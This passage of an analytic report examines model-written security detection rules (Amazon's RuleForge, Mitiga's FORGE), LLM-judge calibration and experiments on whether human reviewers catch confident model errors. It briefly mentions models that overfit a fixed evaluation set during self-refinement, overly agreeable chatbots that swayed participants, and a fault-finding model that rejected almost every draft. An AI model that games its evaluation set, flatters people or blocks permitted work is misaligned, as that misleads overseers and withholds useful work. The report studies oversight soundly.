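Showing the judge two candidates at once could reduce ties. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 which of two responses was better, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The gain was less reliable in stricter tests with four responses. RuleForge would also need to keep the separate fault scores, because a rule can be the better of two and still be bad.

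#### The winner's score

The highest score among several candidates is also too high on average. Some of the winner's lead comes from quality, and some comes from an error in its favour. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this effect. If the true quality of candidates has a standard deviation of $v$ and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of $e$, their formula for the average overstatement can be written as

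$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{v^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five. With $v$ and $e$ both at 0.1, the overstatement is 0.08. A winning rule with a score of 0.80 would then deserve about 0.72, even if the judge had no general tendency to overrate rules. An ECE measured on all candidates would miss this, so a team should measure calibration on the winners.

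Repeated refinement can have a similar effect. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep each version that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. RuleForge uses ten synthetic requests per rule. If it keeps the same ten through all the refinements, a rule can fit those requests better without improving on others. Testing the final rule on new requests would reduce the problem.

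### Output and human review

Garg and colleagues report that RuleForge had a 336% productivity advantage over human rule writing in the last four months of 2025. If that means 336% more rules, it produced about 4.4 rules for every one people wrote. Its output rose by 419% from an earlier baseline, while human output rose by 38%, so the advantage doesn't come from people writing fewer rules. Garg and colleagues leave out the absolute numbers to avoid revealing what Amazon can detect.

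Amazon restates this as a claim that the team produced and validated rules 336% faster than it could by hand. But the original figure compares the number of rules from two sources and doesn't measure the hours of work per rule. Neither account reports the time engineers spent on review, which also counts.

Review also limits the output. Garg and colleagues restricted the number of CVEs that RuleForge processed so that it wouldn't overwhelm the engineers who check the rules. The 336% therefore depends partly on how many rules those engineers could handle. A faster generator would not have increased it by much, but a more accurate judge might have increased it by sending the engineers fewer bad rules.

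The engineers check whether each rule is technically correct, how likely it is to raise false alarms, whether it agrees with threat intelligence and how well it should detect the vulnerability. Their comments go back into the system. Amazon says that moving analysts from writing to review increased output without compromising quality, but it doesn't report how many rules the reviewers rejected or changed, or why. The rejection rate would help support its claim. If reviewers rejected 5% of the rules, they would read about 21 drafts for every 20 they accepted, compared with 40 if they rejected half, in which case the automated checks would have left them with much of the work.

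Only one experiment has published human verdicts. It tested RuleForge, outside the production system, on ten vulnerabilities described in prose. RuleForge wrote rules for eight of them. Human evaluators found four of the rules suitable, some with minor changes or only with low confidence, and four unsuitable. Rules written from templates are probably better, since the model has real attack requests to work from, but how much better is unknown.

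Another extension, which has been tested even less, uses an agent to decide whether a vulnerability needs a rule for web requests, for running programs or for cloud activity. The agent passes difficult cases to an engineer. It made sensible choices in the examples tested, including handing a case to an engineer after several generators had failed. But all of its tools were mock versions that returned prepared results, so the examples tested only the agent's choices, not any rules.

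Amazon probably already has the data for a much better test of the judge. Each production rule that passes the automated checks goes through code review, so it has both a score from the judge and a decision from an expert. Comparing the two would show how calibrated the judge is on the rules that reach reviewers, and whether it misses faults that IP reputation can't reveal. To cover the rules that the judge rejected, the engineers would also have to review a random sample of them.

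## Experiments and surveys on people who check model output

RuleForge sends every finished rule to a security engineer, but Amazon hasn't published how many faults those engineers catch. Most evidence on whether people notice a confident model's mistakes comes from other security work, such as sorting suspicious emails, investigating alerts and writing code.

People who check a model's output can make two kinds of mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, as when an engineer approves the Jira rule with "or" in place of "and" because the model gave it a confidence of 0.9. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when an engineer throws out a sound rule because a model wrote it. A good experiment needs both right and wrong suggestions, because a reviewer who rejected everything would never show automation bias but would be useless.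 It also needs a group that gets no suggestions, for comparison.

Early experiments studied programmers. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code overall than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C*, where 58 students wrote a program in C. Students with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Both assistants are now very old, and the participants were writing code with help rather than reviewing a finished product.

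### Professional analysts and a wrong verdict

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) comes closer to review work. It tested a Microsoft agent that labels emails as malicious or not. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked alone, with the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent.

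The agent made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to call "not malicious", with an explanation borrowed from a harmless email, and one harmless email that it appeared to call malicious. This is how often the analysts judged each kind of email to be malicious:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent | Analysts alone |
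|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Each analyst had only one such email, so these rates correspond to about 26 of 56 people and about 9 of 52. The 29-percentage-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 46 points.

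Over the whole queue, both groups caught about four attacks in five, so the nearly threefold difference in missed attacks did not hold overall. The analysts with the agent also raised fewer than half as many false alarms. They did slightly better than the other group when the agent was right and much worse when it was wrong. For security, this tradeoff is worse than the averages suggest, because an attacker who finds a way past the agent is also more likely to get past the analyst.

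The order of the emails may have contributed along with the verdict. Analysts with the agent saw the mislabelled attack among 19 harmless emails, after all the other malicious ones, and people may look less carefully after a long run of harmless mail. Including the group that saw the same order without verdicts could separate the two effects, but Bono's comparison of errors leaves that group out.

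It's also debatable whether these analysts were checking too little. The trial told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which was true of their queue. Suppose an analyst is as good at spotting attacks as those who worked alone, who flagged 83% of these malicious emails and 35% of the ordinary harmless ones. If an email looks suspicious to this analyst but the agent has cleared it, the probability that it is malicious is

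$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.83}{0.05 \times 0.83 + 0.95 \times 0.35} \approx 0.11.$$

The trial's scoring gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so flagging an email was worthwhile only if it had at least a 20% chance of being malicious. At 11%, the analyst did better to accept the agent's verdict that the email was harmless. Without the agent, the same suspicion would imply a probability of about 37%, and the analyst should flag the email. If a missed attack were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would drop to 9%, and the analyst should flag the email despite the verdict. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a sensible response to a tool that is usually right, from people whose incentives give too little weight to rare misses.

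Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Analysts with the agent did spend longer on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes against 1.9 for analysts alone. The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes. The evidence from the planted false alarms is weak, because the 6-point difference has an interval of about −13 to +25 points, so a moderate bias could easily have gone undetected.

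Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent clears, so no analyst reads them. Analysts caught 54% of the planted misses, all of which would get through if nobody looked. This weakens Bono's argument for closing the emails, which is that analysts mostly agree with the agent about them anyway. A better argument is that closing them saves time. Reading the 20 cleared emails took roughly 37 of the 50 minutes per queue and caught about half an attack on average, while the other five emails took about 13 minutes and yielded 3.5 attacks.

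Skipping the emails the agent had cleared also accounts for most of the trial's main result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. It falls to 3.1 if the agent has 80% precision and sensitivity, close to what Microsoft measures internally, and a larger share of the mail is malicious. The trial is by far the strongest of the experiments here, but a Microsoft employee ran it on a Microsoft product, and all its malicious emails came from a set of eleven.

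### Chatbots and less experienced people

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) let 58 non-experts discuss cases with a chatbot, whereas Bono's analysts got a verdict they couldn't question. In the phishing task, 34 people judged six emails, half of them with help from Llama 2 7B, a small and now outdated model. In the intrusion task, 24 people with a computer science background judged four samples of network traffic, half of them with help from GPT-4.

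| Task | Measure | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing | Sensitivity | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion | Sensitivity | 50% | 59% | 75% |

People using the model had a higher combined score (F1) than people or the model working alone, but the gains could be due to chance. The intrusion figures are consistent with people catching 24 of 41 attacks without the model and 18 of 24 with it, a difference of 16 percentage points with a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The phishing gains are smaller.

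Participants' responses to the advice are more informative. In 28 cases, they switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one. In 14 cases, they kept a wrong answer although the model was right, and in 8 they gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. The advice therefore corrected two thirds of the errors it could have, and it corrected many more errors than it caused.

Participants had fewer opportunities for automation bias than for under-reliance because the models gave far more right advice than wrong. This can make under-reliance look like the bigger problem in these counts. In the intrusion task, 13% of GPT-4's replies were wrong, perhaps six or seven replies, and participants adopted a wrong answer five times. The comparison is rough because one person could receive several replies about the same sample, but it suggests that people usually followed the advice when it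 was wrong.

About half of the replies about phishing stated a definite conclusion, such as "This is a phishing email". The odds that a participant followed the advice were also about 4.8 times as high for these replies as for more tentative ones. Tariq and colleagues warn that confident wording leads people to accept wrong answers, and that people sometimes ignore correct answers that are worded cautiously. However, tone was not randomly assigned, so the model may have been most definite about obvious emails, where participants would have agreed with it anyway. A stronger test would give everyone the same answer, worded assertively for some people and cautiously for others.

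Tariq and colleagues instructed the chatbots to stay independent because overly agreeable ones had swayed participants' decisions in pilot studies. An engineer who checks a rule with an ordinary chatbot doesn't have that protection unless someone adds the instruction to the prompt.

Tariq and colleagues also report a learning effect, because participants who began with the chatbot kept improving after they lost access to it. But participants who began alone also improved, and the study had no group that never used the chatbot, so practice is an equally good explanation.

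Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. Eleven worked unaided and ten could use any language model. The aided students did better on easy and medium tasks. The largest gap was on a harmless email, which 88% of the aided group and 18% of the unaided group identified correctly.

Both groups did well on most of the hard questions, but several aided students got one wrong, choosing automated response systems or deception technology when the answer was sharing threat intelligence. In a matching exercise, they also matched backup capacity to threats that it does little against. Those two results are the study's only evidence that language models mislead people on hard tasks. The study didn't compare the students' answers with the models' own, and some students with access didn't use a model for every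 task, so bad advice is only one possible cause of the errors.

The aided students made broader but more similar suggestions. For password security, 90% of them proposed multi-factor authentication and 90% proposed password managers. Unaided students mostly discussed password complexity, but some had ideas missing from the aided answers, such as fingerprint login. Reviewers who all consult the same model might overlook the same fault, as several model judges do.

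Pekaric and colleagues also measured resilience, using six statements about how well a person recovers from stress. Resilience scores correlated with overall performance at 0.86 in the aided group and 0.49 in the unaided group. The researchers infer that language models mainly amplify the abilities of resilient people. But the groups were so small that the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Resilience scores in the aided group also varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points on a scale from 6 to 30. On the hard tasks, where people most need protection from bad advice, the aided group's correlation was only 0.26, indistinguishable from zero, so there is no good evidence that resilience protects them.

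### Showing analysts a confidence figure

If an assertive tone misleads people, a calibrated confidence score might help them more. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, explore this for alert triage, in which an analyst decides whether to investigate an alert or close it. They had no human subjects. They simulated each analyst as a fixed confidence threshold, with every alert above it investigated.

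The threshold in their proposed display comes from the costs of the two errors. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ and investigating it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a missed attack and $C_{\text{false}}$ that of a false alarm. Investigating is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

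With a missed attack ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This is the same calculation that made flagging worthwhile in the phishing example. Chowdhury and Tanvir applied it to a public set of labelled network traffic, using two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest:

| Simulated display | Investigate at | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
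|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence with a recommendation | 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The large fall in missed attacks is weak evidence about displays because Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed how analysts would respond to them. In the simulation, analysts who see uncalibrated confidence investigate only when it reaches 0.7, and analysts who see a recommendation follow it. Chowdhury and Tanvir also changed the calibration and the threshold together, so the simulation can't separate the two effects. Their additional safety rule, to investigate uncertain alerts with a calibrated confidence between 0.45 and 0.55, never changes a decision because those alerts are already above the 0.09 threshold for investigation. The comparison also omits the simplest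 policy, investigating every alert, which would miss no attacks.

Uncalibrated confidence substantially increased missed attacks for only one classifier. For the random forest, the number of missed attacks was almost the same with the uncalibrated display as with the label-only display, and the total cost was slightly lower with the uncalibrated display.

The simulation shows that calibration isn't enough if the analyst applies the wrong threshold. An alert with a 15% chance of being an attack deserves an investigation if missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, but an analyst may find 15% reassuring. A display could therefore show a recommended action next to the number. Real analysts might ignore the recommendation or grow tired of false alarms, which were more than twice as numerous as with the uncalibrated display. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test this with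 25 students and 15 practitioners. Each participant will judge the same alerts under all three displays, so they may remember some of them.

In Bono's trial, real analysts saw reliability figures for the agent's verdicts and still missed nearly half of the mislabelled attacks. Every analyst who saw the verdicts also saw the figures, so it's unknown whether they would have done worse without the figures. The figures were averages, so "95% correct" applied equally to the 19 harmless emails and the attack among them, and couldn't help analysts pick out the attack. A separate figure for each email could, but only if the agent tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

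### What practitioners report

Surveys cover everyday work, which short experiments can't, but they depend on what people notice and choose to report. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* describes a 2026 AI survey of 536 security and IT professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false positives, trouble with new threats and confident output that turned out to be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that the figure was 45% in 2025. Active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so the increase in reported shortcomings may come from wider use rather than worse tools.

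Two thirds of the practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times. The two-thirds figure is weak evidence of how often the guidance is wrong. Someone who consults a model 200 times a year would have a two-thirds chance of being misdirected at least once even if each consultation had only about a 0.55% chance of misleading them.

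The question also misses undetected errors, which matter most here, because people can report a misdirection only if they discovered it. A practitioner who followed bad advice and never found out would answer "none", as would one who checked everything and was never misled. A team with poor reviewers could therefore report fewer misdirections than a team with good ones.

Answers also depend on the respondent's job. In the SANS Institute's report, 50% of security leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36% of practitioners did. The survey's fourteen sponsors included Google, Microsoft and several security vendors. Their sponsorship is no particular reason to doubt the 63% figure, which doesn't favour companies that sell AI tools. However, people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to respond.

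Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, avoided survey questions and analysed 892 posts about language models from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Opinions depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
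| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |

The forum posts are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. People rarely post to say that a tool gave the right answer, and one person can write several posts, so the 3 to 55 split doesn't mean that 95% of practitioners find the tools unreliable. Nath and colleagues also couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and they note that Reddit users tend to follow new technology more closely than other practitioners.

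One such problem, described in ten posts, is the time that checking takes. One poster had used a language model to write regular expressions (text patterns) for firewall rules and, after checking and correcting the output, wasn't sure it had saved any time. Another said that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting a model-driven system as dealing with actual incidents. By contrast, an analyst claimed that a language model had cut the average time to assess an alert from about 45 minutes to under 2. None of these accounts includes measurements or the number of errors that reviewers missed.

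### From emails to detection rules

None of these experiments asked people to review detection rules written by a model. Some of the rule studies, such as *Beyond the Syntax*, used expert opinions as the standard but didn't test whether the experts were right. The share of bad rules that human reviewers catch is therefore unknown.

The results on emails may not apply to detection rules. An email usually contains much of the evidence an analyst needs, such as the sender, the wording and the links. The text of a detection rule doesn't show the traffic it will be used on, which probably makes its faults harder to see. In the workshops run by Teuwen and colleagues, participants overlooked many such faults even though they could test their own rules. However, a reviewer can run a doubtful rule on past traffic before accepting it, and an engineer who has written hundreds of rules may recognise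 a typical mistake at once.

Bono's method would work for rules with few changes. Researchers could give engineers a mix of sound rules and rules with planted faults, such as an "or" in place of an "and" or a pattern that misses percent-encoded requests. Everyone would see the rules in the same order, but some engineers would see a high confidence level next to a faulty rule, some would see a low one, and some would see none. Running the rules on hidden traffic would confirm which ones were faulty. Researchers should report missed attacks and false alarms separately, because a reviewer who is good at spotting rules that are too broad may still approve ones that are too narrow.

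## Dividing the work between security experts and models

A team that uses a model to write rules has to decide how its engineers should spend their time, even if it doesn't know how many faulty rules reviewers catch. Besides reading finished drafts, engineers can choose which threats the rules should target, write the prompts and review questions, supply test data, watch new rules on live traffic and remove old ones.

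### Who holds the knowledge at each step

| Step | Work for models and other software | Work for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Rank vulnerabilities and gaps in coverage | Say what the organisation runs and what is normal there |
| Writing the prompt and review questions | Apply the questions to every draft | Write them, based on how rules have failed before |
| Drafting | Write the candidates | In hard cases, choose which sign of the attack to look for |
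| Building tests | Generate attack variants and replay traffic | Supply harmless look-alikes and label doubtful cases |
| Judging results | Count matches and misses | Decide which errors are tolerable |
| Releasing | Record what the rule matches | Decide when it may block traffic |
| Retiring | Find overlapping rules and old exceptions | Decide whether anyone still needs them |

Choosing which threats to detect depends on facts about the system being protected. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds optional threat detection rules* (2026) announces 35 ready-made rules that customers can switch on in its threat detection service. They are optional because the same activity, such as signing in without multi-factor authentication, can point to an intruder in one account and be routine in another. A model can rank vulnerabilities by severity, but it can't identify what is routine in an account unless someone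 gives it that information.

Experts should also write the review questions. RuleForge's judge ranked rules better when experts had helped write its questions. In *Automated Detection Engineering* (2026), the cloud security company Mitiga reports a similar experience with its own rule generator, FORGE. Its engineers first wrote down the criteria a rule must meet before release, for instance that a high-severity alert needs more than one signal behind it. A reviewing model now checks every draft against those criteria.

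Drafting seems to depend least on experience. Before their workshops, Teuwen and colleagues tested the participants' knowledge of networks, attacks and Suricata. This knowledge had no significant effect on the quality of their rules or on how long they took. Most of the 60 participants were master's students, so their knowledge may not have varied much, and a study this small could miss a moderate effect. Still, the result gives little reason to reserve drafting for experts.

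An expert may be more useful just before the model drafts a rule. Participants typically spent about a third of their time on a task before they had a valid rule, and their later edits were mostly small changes that kept the original design. If the first version checks the wrong sign, such as a page's name instead of the content of the server's response, later versions probably will too. Telling the model which sign to use could prevent a mistake that later editing rarely removes, though models may start again more readily than people do.

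A model can write attack variants for testing, such as a percent-encoded version of the Jira request. But it shouldn't write the only tests for its own rule, because an encoding missing from the rule is likely to be missing from the tests too. Harmless look-alikes have to come from the organisation's own traffic, stored in a form that software can search. Mitiga says that preparing this data took years and was harder than building the agents. It has an interest in saying so because it sells a platform built on that data, but harmless traffic also removed most of the false alarms in the RuleAutoPilot tests.

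Someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, even if software counts them. Mitiga's first fault-finding model rejected almost every draft rule, since nearly any useful rule carries some risk of false alarms. The company changed it to estimate the risk, suggest a fix and pass the rule on with a warning. Sigma-Hunter likewise leaves the final checks to the analyst.

### Writing criteria or inspecting one rule

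An expert with a free hour could inspect one rule or write a criterion for software to apply to every rule. The better choice depends mostly on the number of rules. If a share $q$ of $N$ rules has a certain fault, and the software catches a share $k$ of those cases, the criterion stops $Nqk$ faulty rules. Inspecting one rule stops $d(1-p)$ faulty rules on average, where $p$ is the chance that the rule is right and $d$ is the share of faults that the expert catches.

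For example, if 3% of drafts miss encoded attacks and the check catches 80% of these, the criterion stops 4.8 faulty rules out of 200. Inspecting one rule that has a 60% chance of being right stops at most 0.4 faulty rules on average. With these numbers, the criterion is the better use of the hour when there are at least 17 rules.

The comparison leaves out how experts learn which criteria to write. A criterion covers only faults that someone has thought of, and reading rules is one of the main ways to find new ones. A new team should therefore start by reading rules and turn each recurring fault into a criterion. Automated checks can also fail on many rules at once. Mitiga's early runs discarded good drafts because the reviewing model put its verdict in a friendly paragraph that the next program couldn't parse.

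Giving the criteria to the people who write the rules may have little effect. Teuwen and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants extra instruction in design principles for rules. Those participants' rules followed the principles slightly better but were no better at detecting attacks.

The principles came from *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), an earlier study by the same group. The study used 30 million alerts from two customers of a security company, and it also produced a tool that checks rules against the principles. Most of the open and commercial rules the company had acquired seemed to look for a proxy, something that accompanies an attack without being part of it. RuleForge's judge checks for the same fault. A tool can check every rule in a large collection, but a rule that breaks a principle may still perform well.

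### When a review is worth its cost

Let $L$ be the loss if the team releases a wrong rule and $c$ the cost of reviewing one. Releasing the rule without a review has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. A review costs $c$ and leaves the faults that the reviewer misses, for a total of $c + (1-d)(1-p)L$. Review is therefore cheaper when

$$d(1-p)L > c.$$

Suppose a faulty rule costs the team $L = 5{,}000$, a review costs $c = 600$, and the reviewer catches every fault ($d = 1$). If the model states a confidence of 0.9 and the team believes it, the team expects a review to prevent a loss of only 500, so it skips the review. If only 60% of such rules work, a review would prevent an expected loss of 2,000, so skipping it costs the team an average of 1,400 per rule. In the invented record of 200 rules, 100 had a stated confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those failed. Releasing all 100 without review would cost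 200,000, while reviewing them would cost 60,000.

The results change when the reviewer misses some faults:

| True chance that the rule is right | Share of faults caught | Expected loss without review | Review cost plus remaining loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 500 | 600 | Skip |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1,000 | 600 | Review |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Skip |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2,000 | 600 | Review |
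| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,600 | Review |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 2,100 | Skip |

With a perfect reviewer, review is worthwhile for any rule with less than an 88% chance of being right. At $d = 0.5$, the threshold drops to 76%, so a rule with an 80% chance goes unreviewed, although it is just as risky as before. The formula assumes that the team would otherwise release the rule, so "skip" doesn't mean that the rule is safe. If the rule's expected loss of 1,000 exceeds the value of its protection, the team should find a better check or drop the rule.

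A team can apply the formula without knowing $d$ or $p$ separately, because it needs only $d(1-p)$, the share of reviewed rules in which the reviewer finds a real fault. Review is worthwhile when this share is above $c/L$, which is 12% in the example. If engineers read 24 comparable rules and find no faults, the team can be about 95% confident that the share is below 12%. A low share can mean that the rules are good or that the reviewers miss the faults. The team can find out which by planting some faulty rules.

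The formula can mislead when faults differ in cost. Suppose a rule has a 30% chance of being too broad, at a loss of 2,000, and a 10% chance of being too narrow, at a loss of 14,000. The average loss per fault is again 5,000. For separate faults, the condition becomes

$$\sum_k d_k\,q_k\,L_k > c,$$

where $q_k$ is the chance of fault $k$, $L_k$ its loss and $d_k$ the chance that the reviewer catches it. A reviewer who catches 70% of the broad rules and 10% of the narrow ones prevents an expected loss of 420 + 140 = 560, so the review isn't worth 600. A reviewer with the opposite strengths prevents 60 + 980 = 1,040, and is worth it despite catching only 25% of all faults compared with the other reviewer's 55%. Separate estimates for each fault, like those from RuleForge's judge, are therefore more useful for this decision than one overall confidence score.

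### Approving every rule, some rules or none

Requiring a person to approve every rule makes most sense when the model gives good and bad rules the same confidence scores, because the team then has no basis for choosing which rules can skip review. Human approval also makes someone responsible for each rule and produces the record of faults that the team needs to estimate $p$.

Amazon requires an engineer's approval for every RuleForge rule, although Garg and colleagues describe their extensions as steps towards fully automated responses to new vulnerabilities. Mitiga's system can't release rules on its own either. It submits them in batches, with the evidence for each rule, and an engineer reviews each batch once. The company says it has released more than 1,000 rules this way in several months, but doesn't report how many rules its engineers rejected or how long they spent on each rule.

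Another policy is to show people only the cases where the model is uncertain, which saves a great deal of work if the model's confidence is informative. Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems with Cross-Domain and In-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, simulated this policy on 1,096 Python functions, about a tenth of them vulnerable. GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether each function was vulnerable. Its confidence was the gap between the log probabilities of its two likeliest answers. The least certain functions went to an expert, and the researchers compared this with sending the same number at random. The F1 scores were:

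| Share sent to the expert | No examples, random | No examples, least certain | With examples, random | With examples, least certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Without examples in the prompt, choosing functions for the expert by uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. With ten examples from a mix of vulnerability types, it was clearly better once the expert saw a quarter of the functions. The examples hardly improved GPT-4o's answers, but they made its confidence much more useful for finding its mistakes. Examples of the same type of vulnerability gave broadly similar results on a smaller set.

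The gains are an upper limit because Farr and colleagues assumed that the expert was always right ($d = 1$). Under this policy, the expert also never sees the cases where the model is confidently wrong. The confidence figures that Amazon's model stated while writing rules barely separated good rules from bad ones, so sending an engineer the least certain rules would probably have worked no better than sending randomly chosen ones. A team that adopts this policy should also review a random sample of the high-confidence rules, or it won't notice if they get worse.

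Some vendors let each customer decide how much to automate. Prophet Security (2026) says in a press release that customers of its AI Detection Engineer, which writes and tunes rules, start by reviewing and approving every change and can allow more automation as their confidence grows. Each recommendation comes with a confidence score and results on historical data, and customers can undo any change.

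The best argument for this flexibility is that $L$ and $c$ differ between organisations. A wrong rule that blocks a hospital's patients does more harm than one that sends a small company a few extra alerts. One of Prophet Security's customers says it lacked the staff to do the work, so its alternative may have been no new rules. Undoing a change quickly also reduces the loss from false alarms, but it helps much less with missed attacks, because nobody knows there is anything to undo.

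However, an organisation can grow more confident in a product just because nobody has noticed its mistakes. The press release gives no error rates and doesn't say whether the confidence scores are calibrated. It would be safer to reduce review only for types of rule with a low measured fault rate, and to keep checking a sample of those rules.

### Objections to relying on reviewers

Models can produce drafts much faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

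The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Engineers wrote about two thirds more commented reviews in total than before, since the 21% applies to 3.1 times as many pull requests. That increase roughly matches the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while approving twice as many changes without comment. Each person's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed about the same, and the extra changes were approved without comment or handled by automation.

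He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This is some evidence that software teams can review less without immediate harm. It is weaker evidence for detection rules, because people usually have a reason to reverse a change when a program fails, while a rule that misses attacks may go unnoticed for months. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets, and many defects never lead to a reversal.

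If reviewers can't keep up, a team can generate fewer rules, as Amazon does by limiting the number of vulnerabilities that RuleForge processes. For example, if a team can review only 50 of 200 drafts, and each draft has a 60% chance of being right, releasing the other 150 unread has an expected loss of 300,000 at the earlier value of $L$. If the team holds them back, it loses only the protection they would have given. The team should then write better criteria before it produces more drafts. Mitiga says its bottleneck has moved from writing rules to reviewing them, as it wanted, but engineers' time still limits the output.

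Another objection is that approval can become a formality. Silent approvals doubled, which is consistent with this, although a reviewer may also approve silently after reading a good change carefully. In the phishing trial, professional analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had apparently cleared. If reviewers catch few faults, an approval step mostly adds work and a false sense of safety. In the worked example, with a 60% chance that the rule is right, review is not worthwhile if reviewers catch fewer than 30% of faults.

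A team could make approval more demanding by having reviewers run each rule on past traffic and write down one way it might fail before they see the model's score. The team could also plant an occasional faulty rule to measure how often reviewers catch one and to give them a reason to stay alert. These measures take time and raise $c$, so they are most useful for rules where a mistake would do serious damage.

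People may also lose the ability to judge rules if they stop writing them. He and colleagues cite a conceptual paper on how reliance on AI can erode developers' ability to check its output, but nobody seems to have measured this for detection rules. The workshop results are slightly reassuring because people with little experience wrote rules almost as good as the experts'. But a two-hour exercise doesn't test whether people can spot an unusual fault in someone else's rule, or whether that skill fades.

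Mitiga's engineers wrote and checked rules by hand before they drew up their rulebook. A team that has never done this work would find it harder to write good criteria, and old criteria may not cover new kinds of attack. Engineers could therefore write a small share of the rules themselves, without seeing the model's drafts. This would keep them in practice, and running both versions on the same traffic could reveal faults in either one.

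### Observing a rule before it blocks

A rule can run on live traffic and record what it matches without blocking anything or alerting analysts. This lets a team find false alarms that its tests missed, before those false alarms affect anyone. AWS recommends this "dry-run" mode for its optional GuardDuty rules, so customers can see how well a rule works in their own account.

Observation can supply far more harmless examples than a small test. If a rule flags none of $n$ randomly chosen harmless requests, its false-alarm share is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 requests, which a busy site receives quickly. But requests from one afternoon aren't a random sample of the year, and even a week of observation can miss a payroll program that runs once a month.

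Observation also reveals little about missed attacks, since an attack may not occur during that time. The team still has to replay known attacks and their variants. The rule offers no protection during observation, which is a serious drawback if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability.

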